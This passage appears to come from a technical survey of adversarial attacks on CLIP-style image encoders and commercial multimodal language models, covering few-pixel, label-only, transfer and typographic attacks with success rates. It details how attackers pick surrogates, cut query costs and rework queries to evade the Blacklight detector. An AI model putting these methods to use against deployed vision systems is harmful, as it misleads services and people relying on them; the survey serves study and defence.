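The attacks so far change almost every pixel slightly. An attacker can instead change a handful of pixels to any colour. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed an early classifier's label for 16% of ImageNet test pictures by altering a single pixel in each. They searched for the pixel with differential evolution, which needs the model's probabilities but no gradients.

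*Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) applied the method to CLIP ViT-B/32 and three similar models, ALIGN, AltCLIP and GroupViT. The search keeps 300 candidate perturbations. For scattered pixels, each pixel is described by five numbers, two for its position and three for its colour. In every round, the attack makes 300 new candidates by adding 0.55 times the difference between two random candidates to the best one so far, then mixing in values from existing candidates. It queries the model with each new candidate and keeps the best 300 of the 600. A targeted attack ranks candidates by the target label's probability minus the highest probability of any other label. A hundred rounds take 30,000 queries.

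Botocan and colleagues attacked each model on 100 ImageNet photographs that it had labelled correctly, changing 4, 9 or 16 pixels, at most 0.032% of the picture. Scattered pixels worked best against CLIP. Targeted attacks succeeded on 50% of the photographs with four pixels and 68% with 16, and untargeted attacks succeeded about ten percentage points more often. ALIGN was the most vulnerable model. Changing a block of four by four pixels, 0.019% of its larger input, made it mislabel 99% of the photographs, and the targeted version succeeded on 74%.

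Botocan and colleagues attribute ALIGN's weakness to its convolutional image encoder, because a compact block can completely fill the encoder's small filters. The evidence for this is thin, because ALIGN was the only one of the four models with such an encoder. They also tested two ordinary convolutional classifiers, which were harder to attack than any of the four and more vulnerable to scattered pixels than to blocks, so something else about ALIGN may be responsible. Even blocks with random positions and colours, without any evolution, made ALIGN mislabel about 85% of the photographs within the same 30,000 queries.

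These perturbations are small in area, but they aren't invisible in the sense of a perturbation budget. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) points out that few-pixel attacks limit the number of changed pixels but not the strength of each change, so a pixel may go from black to white, a change of 255/255. Someone who looks closely could well spot a bright block of 16 pixels on a plain background, while a few dots in a patch of gravel would be easy to miss, though Botocan and colleagues did not test this with viewers. An attacker can make the dots fainter by penalising strong changes during the search. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) did this with five pixels in very small pictures and reduced the average change to about 19/255 per colour value, at which few or none of the pixels were noticeable.

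The attack also altered the pictures after the resizing that normally comes before the encoder. A service that shrinks uploaded pictures itself will blend single pixels with their neighbours, and the attacker would have to allow for that.

### When the service returns only a label

An attacker who sees only the top label can start from a picture that already gets a different label and work back towards the original. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first effective method of this kind, the Boundary Attack. To get the apple labelled "iPod", the attacker could start with a photograph of an iPod and blend the apple into it. If an even mix still gets "iPod", the attacker tries a mix with more apple, and if not, one with less. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries locate the boundary between the labels to within a thousandth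 of the distance between the two photographs. The attacker then tries small random moves along the boundary and towards the apple photograph, and keeps those that leave the label at "iPod". For an untargeted attack, the starting point can be random noise.

Newer methods often search over directions instead. For a direction $\theta$ from the original picture, let $g(\theta)$ be the distance at which the label changes. The attacker wants the direction with the smallest $g$. Measuring $g$ takes a series of queries, but comparing two directions can take far fewer. *ADBA* (2024) moves the same distance in two directions and queries the model for the label at each point. If the label has changed in only one direction, that direction has the smaller $g$, and the attacker doesn't need to find the exact boundary.

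Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. Their attack starts from a pattern based on the picture's mix of coarse and fine detail, which tends to be closer to the boundary than a uniform or random start. It then reverses runs of neighbouring values in that pattern, instead of cutting the picture into equal blocks. They tested untargeted attacks on a large CLIP-style model, ViT-H/14, using 200 pictures from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The budget was again about 13/255.

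| Queries allowed | Success rate, Liu and colleagues | Success rate, *ADBA* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 20.5% |
| 500 | 67.5% | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 78.5% | 61.0% |
| 3,000 | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| 15,000 | 98.0% | 95.5% |

The model's errors on unattacked pictures don't seem to have inflated these rates, since several of the methods compared had a success rate of 0% after ten queries. Half the pictures needed no more than 100 queries, but some took thousands. An ordinary ImageNet classifier was easier to attack, with a success rate of 97.5% after 1,000 queries. Botocan and colleagues instead found CLIP-style models more fragile than ordinary classifiers. But they tested smaller models with a different kind of attack, and Liu and colleagues used different pictures for the two models, so neither result establishes which kind of model is easier to attack.

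Public surrogates can also help with label-only attacks. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, calculate gradients on surrogate models and use queries to measure how well each gradient applies to the target. They attacked CLIP ViT-L/14, apparently aiming for any wrong label, on 1,000 pictures that CLIP and all the surrogates had labelled correctly. After 10,000 queries, an older method without surrogates had succeeded on 19.4% of the pictures, while the new method had succeeded on 51.4% with one surrogate and 89.8% with five. All five were ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so the attacker did not need a model that resembled CLIP. Ma and colleagues limited the total change to the picture rather than the change to each value. Their limit works out to a root-mean-square change of about 8/255 per value, which is stricter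 than Liu and colleagues' budget.

Targeted attacks need many more queries when the model returns only a label. Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures, with a median of 2.7 million queries. They replaced the missing score by adding random noise to the picture many times and counting how often it kept the target label. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that such attacks usually take 10,000 to 50,000 queries. Starting from a perturbation computed on CLIP cut the average for one such attack on an ordinary classifier from 10,522 queries to 2,350 at 16/255, and half the pictures needed no more than 12. The early queries are often the least productive, because the attacker starts with a picture of something else. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) therefore delays the fine search along the decision boundary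 until the picture is fairly close to the original.

Most of these query attacks use perturbation budgets of 13/255 or 16/255, whereas a white-box attack on CLIP needs only about 1/255. So an attacker who can only send queries may reach a similar success rate, but usually with a change that people are more likely to notice.

### Price, rate limits and detection

Queries to an embedding service can be very cheap. Amazon charged $0.00006 per picture for Titan when Zhang and colleagues tested it, and they put the average cost of their query attack at $125.51 per 100 pictures, or about $1.26 each. That is probably too low, because their average of 20,919 queries per picture seems to leave out the 70% of attacks that failed. If those attacks had run to the limit of 100,000 queries, the average would have been at least 70,000. Each failure would have cost $6, bringing the cost of a successful picture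 to about $15. This is still affordable for someone with a few pictures to disguise, but Google's embedding service charged about 40 times as much per query, so the same attack there would cost hundreds of dollars per success.

Time can be a bigger obstacle than money, because providers often limit how quickly a user may send queries. At one query per second, 20,000 queries take more than five hours. These limits don't matter for the untargeted attacks that need the fewest queries. Liu and colleagues also attacked the image-labelling services of Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga with perturbations of about 13/255, and changed the label on 75% to 100% of the pictures with an average of about 20 queries. These services have long lists of labels, so some of the new labels may have been closely related to the old ones.

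A provider can also detect an attack from its queries, which are usually near-copies of one picture. Ordinary customers rarely send such queries. A detector called Blacklight computes a short fingerprint of every incoming picture and raises an alarm when too many recent fingerprints match. Liu and colleagues ran six earlier label-only attacks against an ImageNet classifier protected by Blacklight. The detector caught five of them every time and the sixth 95% of the time, typically within about ten queries. It also detected their own attack on more than three quarters of the pictures.

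Liu and colleagues then changed the attack so that its queries resembled each other less. The new version evaded Blacklight completely and still changed the label on 41% to 43% of the pictures within 100 queries. They tested only one detector, at its standard settings. A stricter threshold might catch more of these attacks, but it would probably also flag more customers who upload several similar photographs.

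## Attacks built on one model and used on another

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate and sends the target only the finished picture. The attacker doesn't have to pay for thousands of queries, and a detector that looks for near-copies won't find any. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), a paper on attacking CLIP, describes transfer attacks as more practical, stealthy and cost-effective than query attacks for these reasons. But the attacker gets no feedback from the target, except in hybrid attacks, such as the one on Titan, that add queries afterwards. A perturbation that always works on the surrogate may have no effect on the target.

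### Why a perturbation carries over

Suppose an attacker has computed a perturbation δ on a surrogate. Close to the original picture, adding δ changes the target model's loss $L_T$ by about

$$L_T(x+\delta) - L_T(x) \approx \nabla_x L_T(x)^{\top}\delta$$

The attacker can't calculate the target model's gradient, so they use the surrogate's gradient to choose the perturbation δ. If the two gradients point in similar directions, δ also raises the target's loss.

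The surrogate and the target don't have to be very similar. In the invented apple example, a step of 1/255 along the model's own gradient shifted the gap between "apple" and "iPod" by 0.059. Suppose every pixel value matters equally, and the surrogate's gradient has the same sign as the target's for 55% of the values and the opposite sign for the rest. The wrong changes cancel most of the right ones, leaving a tenth of the effect, or about 0.006 for each 1/255 of budget. "Apple" leads by 0.03, so the attack fails at 4/255, which shifts the gap by 0.024, but works at 8/255, which shifts it by 0.047. If the signs agreed for only 51% of the values, the attack would fail even at 16/255. Real models don't respond linearly over such distances, but the example shows why transfer attacks usually need larger budgets than white-box attacks.

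Models that recognise the same objects must respond to some of the same features, so their gradients should agree to some extent. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, tried to separate these shared features from the surrogate's peculiarities. They computed perturbations for CLIP on real photographs, on random noise and on the average of all the pictures in a collection, then added each perturbation to a real photograph. All three kinds worked on the surrogate. On ALBEF and TCL, which unlike CLIP combine image and text features in a further network, the perturbations made on noise or on the average picture lost much more of their effect than those made on photographs. They transferred better to a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder than to ALBEF and TCL. The gradients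 showed a similar pattern. Part of a surrogate's gradient seems to depend on what is in the picture and transfer widely, while another part transfers mainly to closely related models.

### Finding changes that other models share

Most techniques for improving transfer try to avoid changes that work only on the surrogate. One of the oldest is the momentum in MIM, where $m$ is the running total of past gradients:

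$$m^{t+1} = \mu\, m^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^{t})}{\|\nabla_x L(x^{t})\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(m^{t+1})\right)$$

Inkawhich and colleagues set the decay factor μ to 1, so old gradients kept their full weight. Gradients for a pixel value cancel out if they keep changing sign and add up if they keep the same sign. A direction that stays useful as the picture changes is less likely to depend on a quirk in how the surrogate responds to one version of the picture.

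Random resizing works in a similar way. At about half the steps, Inkawhich and colleagues' attack resized the picture to a random width between 170 and 224 pixels before calculating the gradient. A perturbation that relies on the exact position of each pixel stops working when the picture is resized. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* that random crops, shifts, noise and resizing together roughly doubled the success rate of an image attack computed on CLIP and used on TCL, from 5.3% to 11.6% in one test and from 9.1% to 16.6% in another.

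Vision transformers make this kind of averaging particularly useful. Zhao and colleagues compared the gradients from two random crops of the same picture and found a cosine similarity below 0.1 once the overlap dropped below 80%. Because a transformer's patches form a fixed grid, moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. Their attack therefore averages the gradients from $K$ crops at each step. If each gradient is the sum of a shared part $\bar g$ and a part $\xi_k$ that is specific to the crop, the average is

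$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k = \bar g + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\xi_k$$

If the crop-specific parts are unrelated, averaging over $K$ crops divides their size by $\sqrt{K}$, so ten crops cut it to about a third and leave the shared part intact. Together with the other changes, this averaging raised the similarity between gradients at successive steps from almost zero to about 0.2.

An attacker can also target embeddings instead of labels. This doesn't require the product's label list, and it lets the same perturbation affect products that use the encoder for different tasks. In a targeted attack, the attacker can aim for the embedding of another image instead of a text embedding. Zhao and colleagues credit AttackVLM, a 2023 method, with showing that this works better. This may be because CLIP's text embeddings lie in a separate region from its image embeddings, and the relative position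 of the two regions may differ in other models.

### Choosing the surrogates

Inkawhich and colleagues ran one of the first large comparisons in 2023, with eight CLIP models from OpenAI and LAION. They used "Away From Start" with a budget of 16/255, 20 steps, momentum and random resizing. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-label subset of ImageNet.

| Surrogate | Accuracy on the surrogate | Average accuracy on the other CLIP models |
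|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.5% | 51.3% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 0.4% | 46.1% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 3.3% | 56.0% |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 0.2% | 40.6% |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 1.3% | 26.6% |
| LAION ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 | Not given | 15.3% |
| The same two and DINOv2 | Not given | 10.4% |

An attack on several surrogates adds up their losses, so it favours changes that work on all of them. Attacks using two surrogates cut the other models' accuracy to 15.3%, compared with 26.6% for the best single surrogate. Adding DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions, as a third surrogate lowered accuracy further, even though every target was a CLIP model. The three-surrogate attack cut average accuracy to 4.0% on pet breeds but only to 20.5% on a part of ImageNet, perhaps because that part had only 20 labels.

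Inkawhich and colleagues thought ViT-H/14 might have been the best single surrogate because of its size. The evidence is mixed. Larger LAION models transferred better, but OpenAI's largest model was the worst surrogate in the table. When Zhao and colleagues compared ten encoders, LAION's small ViT-B/32 had the best average. LAION's advantage over OpenAI in the 2023 test may also be partly due to the choice of targets, since five of the eight came from LAION.

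Similarity between surrogate and target probably matters more than size. In Inkawhich and colleagues' tests on pet breeds, perturbations built on two LAION transformers transferred better to a third LAION transformer, ViT-L/14, than to LAION's largest convolutional model. Attacking one of the surrogates directly often took only half the perturbation budget for the same effect. Perturbations built on the same two surrogates cut the accuracy of a large DINOv2 model to 38.1%. Those built on a small DINOv2 model cut it to 3.2%, and those built on all three surrogates cut it to 2.5%. In the RoZ benchmark, perturbations built on ResNet-152, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, transferred only weakly to CLIP-style models.

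A surrogate can also work well against one commercial product and poorly against another. Zhao and colleagues tried pairs of surrogates with the same patch size on three multimodal language models from 2024 and 2025. Attacks built on two CLIP models with 32-pixel patches succeeded 70% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 3.7, but those built on a pair with 14-pixel patches succeeded only 6% of the time. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 14-pixel pair did better, with 94% to the 32-pixel pair's 79%. An attacker who doesn't know which patch size will work can combine several. Attacks built on four CLIP models with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels succeeded 67% of the time against Claude 3.7 and 99% of the time against GPT-4o.

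Transferred attacks can also produce a label the attacker chose. Inkawhich and colleagues made noise pictures that always got the intended label on one of the surrogates. On OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the pictures got the intended label 77.8% of the time with pet breeds as labels and 94.0% of the time with 20 ImageNet labels. This was probably easier than changing the label of a photograph, because the pictures had no original object to hide.

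### Matching photographs with captions

Recent studies of transfer between CLIP-style models often test retrieval instead of labelling. In text retrieval, the model ranks captions by how well they match a photograph, and in image retrieval it ranks photographs by how well they match a caption. Yu, Cao and colleagues include only cases where the model ranked the correct match first before the attack, and they count the attack as successful if that match then ranks lower. This is a fairly lenient test, because a drop to second place is enough. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a correct caption still ranked second after the attack.

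Shen and colleagues' method, Reorienting Adversarial Optimization, appeared in November 2026. It keeps the gradients from earlier steps and mixes them in random proportions to make ten trial moves. It then discards the moves that don't make the match worse than it was for the unaltered picture, calculates a new gradient at each remaining point and combines the results. It also replaces one word in the caption. Yu, Cao and colleagues published DeBias-Attack in June 2026, which also changes one word and uses their finding about peculiarities of the surrogate. Alongside the usual gradient $g$, it computes a reference gradient $r$ with a perturbation made on an almost meaningless average picture. It then removes most of the part of $g$ that points in the same direction as $r$:

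$$d = g - 0.9\,\frac{\max(g^{\top} r,\, 0)}{\|r\|_2^2}\, r$$

The table shows success rates on Flickr30k with a CLIP vision transformer as the surrogate. In each cell, text retrieval comes first and image retrieval second.

| Target | Reorienting Adversarial Optimization, 2/255 | DeBias-Attack, 8/255 | Plain PGD in the DeBias-Attack study |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a convolutional encoder | 83.5%, 84.7% | 83.0%, 84.1% | 13.5%, 17.2% |
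| ALBEF | 32.0%, 49.9% | 61.5%, 67.2% | 3.3%, 6.2% |
| TCL | 33.8%, 53.0% | 65.0%, 70.0% | 4.8%, 8.6% |
| Average | 56.16% | 71.8% | 8.9% |

Both methods are far better than PGD alone. Co-Attack, a method from 2022, averaged 23.3% under Shen and colleagues' conditions, so the field has made progress.

DeBias-Attack's higher average doesn't show that it is the better method, because its image perturbation budget was four times as large. Comparisons with two older attacks that both studies tested are also inconclusive. DeBias-Attack beat SGA by more than Reorienting Adversarial Optimization did (33 percentage points versus 27), but it beat SA-AET by less (18 versus 25).

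These figures also overstate what an invisible perturbation achieves, because the attacker changes a word in the caption too. When Shen and colleagues changed only the picture, the success rates on TCL fell from 33.8% and 53.0% to 13.9% and 18.7%. Changing only the word, which is a visible change, gave higher rates of 20.1% and 40.4%. Someone who uploads a picture to a labelling service usually can't edit the service's labels, so the picture-only figures are more relevant to that attacker.

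Transfer can be easier in one direction than the other. In Shen and colleagues' tests, attacks built on ALBEF and used on CLIP succeeded in 62.3% of text retrievals, compared with 32.0% for attacks built on CLIP and used on ALBEF. ALBEF may be a better surrogate, but CLIP seems to be an easier target too. In Yu, Cao and colleagues' tests, an attack that changed only a word succeeded about 29% of the time on the CLIP transformer and 10% to 12% of the time on ALBEF, whichever of the two models the attacker used as the surrogate.

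DeBias-Attack's correction helps mainly against models whose designs differ from the surrogate's. With ALBEF as the surrogate, it raised the success rate in text retrieval on the CLIP transformer from 56.9% to 70.1%, but on TCL, which resembles ALBEF, the rate fell from 93.3% to 91.9%. This fits Yu, Cao and colleagues' explanation, since the part of the gradient that they remove should still work on models similar to the surrogate.

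### One pattern for many pictures

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to any picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea for ordinary classifiers in 2017. In its simplest form, the attacker maximises the average loss over a collection of $N$ training pictures:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i+\delta)$$

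A universal pattern computed on a varied enough collection of pictures also works on pictures outside it. Computing the pattern may take a long time, but applying it takes one addition per picture. A strong attack on individual pictures can take about four minutes per picture on a single graphics card, or almost three days for 1,000 pictures. But a universal pattern can't adapt to each picture, so it probably needs a larger perturbation budget for the same success rate. It is also the same every time, so a provider who discovers it could search for other copies.

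Universal patterns cannot depend on the details of one picture, which may help them transfer between models too. *X-Transfer Attacks* develops patterns for CLIP that also work on other data, kinds of pictures, models and tasks, a combination it calls "super transferability". The perturbations that Yu, Cao and colleagues computed on noise disrupted CLIP's matching of real photographs that had not been used to compute them. They lost much of their effect on less similar models, however, so a perturbation that does not depend on the picture will not necessarily transfer broadly, and the choice of surrogates still matters.

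An attacker may also want a perturbation that still works after the target model is trained further. Ban and Dong designed universal perturbations to attack products whose developers download a public model and fine-tune it. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that this method assumes the attacker knows which model the developers downloaded and has a fairly large collection of suitable pictures.

### Wrong descriptions from commercial models

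Perturbations computed on CLIP encoders can also make commercial multimodal language models describe the wrong scene. The attacker chooses a source photograph and a target photograph, then changes the source within the perturbation budget until several CLIP models give it an embedding close to the target's. The attacker then uploads the altered photograph to the commercial model and asks for a description. Another language model compares this description with one of the target photograph and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score passes a threshold.

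Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, built O-Attack on three CLIP surrogates. The attack compares pictures at several of the surrogates' late layers instead of only the last one. The team had found that some of a surrogate's earlier layers resembled those of a multimodal language model more closely than the final layers did. O-Attack also switches off random parts of the surrogates at each step and penalises perturbations that work much better on some surrogates or crops than on others.

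| Study | Models attacked | Budget | Score needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 16/255 | 0.3 | 60% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 16/255 | 0.3 | 61% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16/255 | 0.3 | 97% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three GPT-6 models | 8/255 | 0.3 | 44% to 51% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three GPT-6 models | 4/255 | 0.3 | At most 20% |
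| Nie and colleagues | Ten commercial models | 16/255 | Above 0.5 | 77.1% on average |
| Nie and colleagues | Six of the ten | 12/255 | Above 0.5 | 67.3% on average |
| Nie and colleagues | Six of the ten | 8/255 | Above 0.5 | 47.7% on average |

The two studies' success rates are not directly comparable. On Nie and colleagues' scale, two descriptions that score 0.3 to 0.5 share a general theme but are not very similar, while two that score 0.5 to 0.7 have the same subject. Their threshold is therefore stricter, but they attacked older models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also tested Zhao and colleagues' attack under their own conditions. It succeeded 65.5% of the time on average across the ten models and 46.5% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 77.2% for O-Attack. O-Attack may also be stronger on the GPT-6 models, but Nie and colleagues did not test those.

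Stricter scoring can change the results considerably. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5 when scored by similarity, but only 48% of the time when the description had to match all the keywords for the target. Yu, Cao and colleagues used a much weaker test, counting a success when CLIP's similarity between the picture and the description fell below the average for unattacked pictures. DeBias-Attack succeeded about 67% of the time on GPT-4o by this measure, but roughly half of unattacked pictures should fall below their own average too. On BLIP-2, an older open model, the success rate was only 10.5%, so it is hard to know what the measure captures.

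The figures are also somewhat noisy. Zhao and colleagues' main tests used 100 pairs of pictures, so a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In a separate comparison of step sizes, settings that appear to match those of the main tests gave 69% on both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Newer models are not consistently harder to attack. The success rate of Zhao and colleagues' attack fell from 99% on GPT-4o to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers used different language models as judges for the older and newer tests, which may explain part of these changes. Better surrogates can partly offset such drops. Adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small open multimodal model, to the four CLIP models raised the success rate to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

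Adding surrogates helps less once an attack has several. On six commercial models, O-Attack averaged 60.0% with one surrogate, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. The method can matter more than the number of surrogates, since M-Attack, an older attack, averaged only 39.7% on these models with the same three surrogates.

More reasoning doesn't reliably protect the target model. When Nie and colleagues turned on high-effort reasoning in GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. The attacker computes the perturbations without knowing what a user will ask, but they still cut the average accuracy of six commercial models on a standard set of questions about pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%.

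Models' descriptions of an altered picture often keep something of the original. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a motorboat to resemble one of sheep in a field, and several models described sheep in or on a vehicle, sometimes with the boat's Yamaha logo. When they altered a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water, many descriptions put ducks or geese beside a colourful dock. Some models called such pictures surreal or digitally manipulated but still described the animals from the target image. A person reading these descriptions might well suspect that something was wrong with the picture, but a program that only searched them for "sheep" would miss the problem.

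## Attacks that write a misleading word in the image

Every attack described so far needs a computer to find the right pixel changes, but writing a misleading word takes "no more technology than pen and paper", as OpenAI pointed out in a March 2021 post. OpenAI named these typographic attacks. The apple that CLIP labelled "iPod" is one of the post's examples. In another, CLIP mistook a dog for a piggy bank because of dollar signs printed over the picture.

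### How often OpenAI's words worked

A few chosen photographs can't show how often such an attack succeeds, so Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) automated it in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the paper behind OpenAI's post. They printed the same text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same font and at the same eight positions. An attack succeeded if the text changed the photograph's top label from another label to the one the attacker wanted. The model, a mid-sized convolutional version of CLIP, labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly before the attack.

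| Text in the picture | Label the attacker wanted | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks reached 97%. The dollar signs failed on nearly two thirds of the photographs, so the dog in OpenAI's post was a favourable case, but this is still a good result for a targeted attack with ImageNet's 1,000 labels to choose from. The "pixels changed" column counts every pixel that the letters altered. It is not a perturbation budget, because those pixels could change by any amount.

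These success rates come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict ImageNet labels from CLIP's image features without using the text encoder. The probe learned "waste container" from photographs of bins, but it also predicted that label when the word "trash" was written in the image. The image encoder must therefore give a picture of the word some of the same features as a picture of the object, and Goh and colleagues traced this to individual units that respond to both. They tested zero-shot classification separately, and the attacks worked there too.

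### Choosing the word

The obvious word to write is the name of the label the attacker wants. Goh and colleagues searched ImageNet's label names for short ones that worked, and found "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library". They found three more attacks by looking for units inside the model that responded to particular text. A unit that responded to piggy banks also responded to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs, and one that responded to waste containers also responded to "trash", "waste" and "garbage".

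Goh and colleagues needed white-box access to choose those three texts, because inspecting units requires the model's weights, but anyone can now copy the texts. Both methods also keep only the words that work, so the 95.4% for "trash" is a poor estimate of how well an untested word would work.

The written word doesn't have to be on the list of labels, as "meow" shows. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Miller Noever (2021) tried many variations of this attack on CLIP with ImageNet's labels, one picture at a time. Writing "beetle" on an apple produced the label "bee", although "beetle" was not on the list. But a vague word can fail. "Sleeping bag", "punching bag" and "plastic bag" each overrode a picture of a purse, while "bag" alone left the label at "purse", probably because a purse is a kind of bag.

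In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues moved further away from using label names. They looked for text and graphics common on web pages, such as logos, that a model may have learned to associate with a label. Their text attacks worked better than earlier typographic attacks, but an attacker has to search for these associations because nobody can guess them in advance.

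The word's similarity to the picture also matters, because the model chooses the label with the highest similarity. In the earlier invented example, a photograph of an apple had similarities of 0.25 for "apple", 0.24 for "pear" and 0.22 for "iPod". Suppose that writing a label's name in the picture raises its similarity by 0.02 and leaves the others unchanged. Writing "pear" would then raise its similarity to 0.26, enough to beat "apple", while writing "iPod" would raise its similarity only to 0.24. An attacker who wants any wrong answer therefore has a better chance with the name of something that resembles the object.

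The same reasoning applies when an attacker wants to alter many pictures without repeating a word, for instance because a filter checks for repeats. The attacker can use a public CLIP model to calculate how similar each word is to each picture, then put each word on a picture it already matches fairly well. This is a sort of transfer attack in which the attacker uses the public model as a surrogate to choose words instead of pixel changes.

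Language can also limit which words an attacker can use. Goh and colleagues found units that responded to "thank you" in English, French, German and Spanish, but no case in which CLIP linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. A note in Chinese would probably have had little effect on those models, though later models trained on more languages may differ.

### Size, place and lettering

The word an attacker chooses must also be legible to the model. Noever and Miller Noever wrote "bike" in small letters on a photograph of a Model T Ford, which lowered CLIP's confidence but didn't change its answer. Larger text reading "mountain bike" or "oxcart" did change it. Because they changed both the wording and the size, we can't tell from this example how much each contributed.

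Goh and colleagues picked their eight positions arbitrarily, so an attack can succeed without careful placement. Surrounding text matters more. On an empty crossword grid, the words "meat loaf" were enough to change the label, but when Noever and Miller Noever filled the background with other words, "meat loaf" had to be much larger to have the same effect. Similarly, a picture of a keyboard was labeled "space bar" when those words were printed across it, but not when the same letters matched the style and spacing of the keys.

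Capital letters and decorated fonts made no significant difference, but lettering that looked like something else did. CLIP labelled the word "alphabet" as "spider web" when the letters were made of webs, and it failed to read "maze" in letters that looked like a maze. In one case, an attack that had worked with black letters failed with red ones. Misspellings gave mixed results. These are all single examples, so they are better treated as suggestions for an attacker to try than as rules.

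Noever and Miller Noever call their written-word attacks white-box because CLIP's weights are public. Goh and colleagues call the same kind of attack black-box and say that anyone could use it, "including six year olds". Neither team needed gradients to make the pictures.

### Sticky notes in real scenes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the attack works when the word is handwritten and photographed with the object, instead of printed over a stored photograph. Each of its 1,162 photographs shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase written on it. Nine people took the pictures on different smartphones, in homes, shops and streets. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words, including some that would matter to a self-driving car, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

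Every photograph has two edited versions. In the cleaned version, a patch of the note's own colour hides the writing. In the synthetic version, the same word appears on the note in a standard computer font and the original ink colour. The blank note serves as a control, because any loss of accuracy relative to it must come from the word and not the paper. Fort's stickers covered part of a very small picture, so the effect of the word is harder to separate from the effect of the sticker itself.

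Earlier collections were less varied. The largest, RTA-100 (Azuma and Matsui, 2023), has 1,000 photographs but only 100 objects and 100 words. PAINT has 110 photographs, and a collection by Materzyńska and colleagues has 180, with 20 objects and eight words. With so few words, a model's result may depend heavily on how it responds to each one.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-style models with only two candidate labels per photograph, the object and the written word, so random guessing would score 50%. For a clock next to a note reading "taxi", the labels were "clock" and "taxi". They put each label into 32 templates and averaged the resulting text embeddings.

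| Model | Trained by or on | No word | Handwritten | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.76% | 36.61% | 22.39% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.14% | 40.14% | 26.61% |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | OpenAI | 99.22% | 33.85% | 26.44% |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool | 99.48% | 74.68% | 68.56% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION | 98.45% | 74.68% | 56.16% |
| ViT-g/14 | LAION | 99.05% | 61.93% | 47.03% |
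| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% |

Across all 99 models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average and the synthetic ones by 36. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with the larger input did far worse than guessing. It chose the word on the note for about two thirds of the photographs, although it recognised nearly all the objects when the note was blank. Its accuracy was similarly low on the older collections, at 33.64% on PAINT and 39.90% on RTA-100.

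The average includes about a dozen models that were trained on relatively little data and lost almost no accuracy when a word was present. Some of these recognised only about three quarters of the objects even without a word, so they are not good alternatives. Models that scored above 90% on the cleaned photographs chose the written word over the object in about 31% of cases when it was handwritten and about 43% when it was synthetic text.

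Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic text is a reliable substitute for handwriting. For CLIP-style models, this holds for identifying which photographs are vulnerable. When the handwritten word worked, the synthetic one also worked about 95% of the time. But synthetic text overstates how often handwriting succeeds, presumably because a clean font is easier to read. A study that uses only synthetic text will probably make the attack look somewhat stronger than it would be with handwriting.

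### Why some models are misled more often

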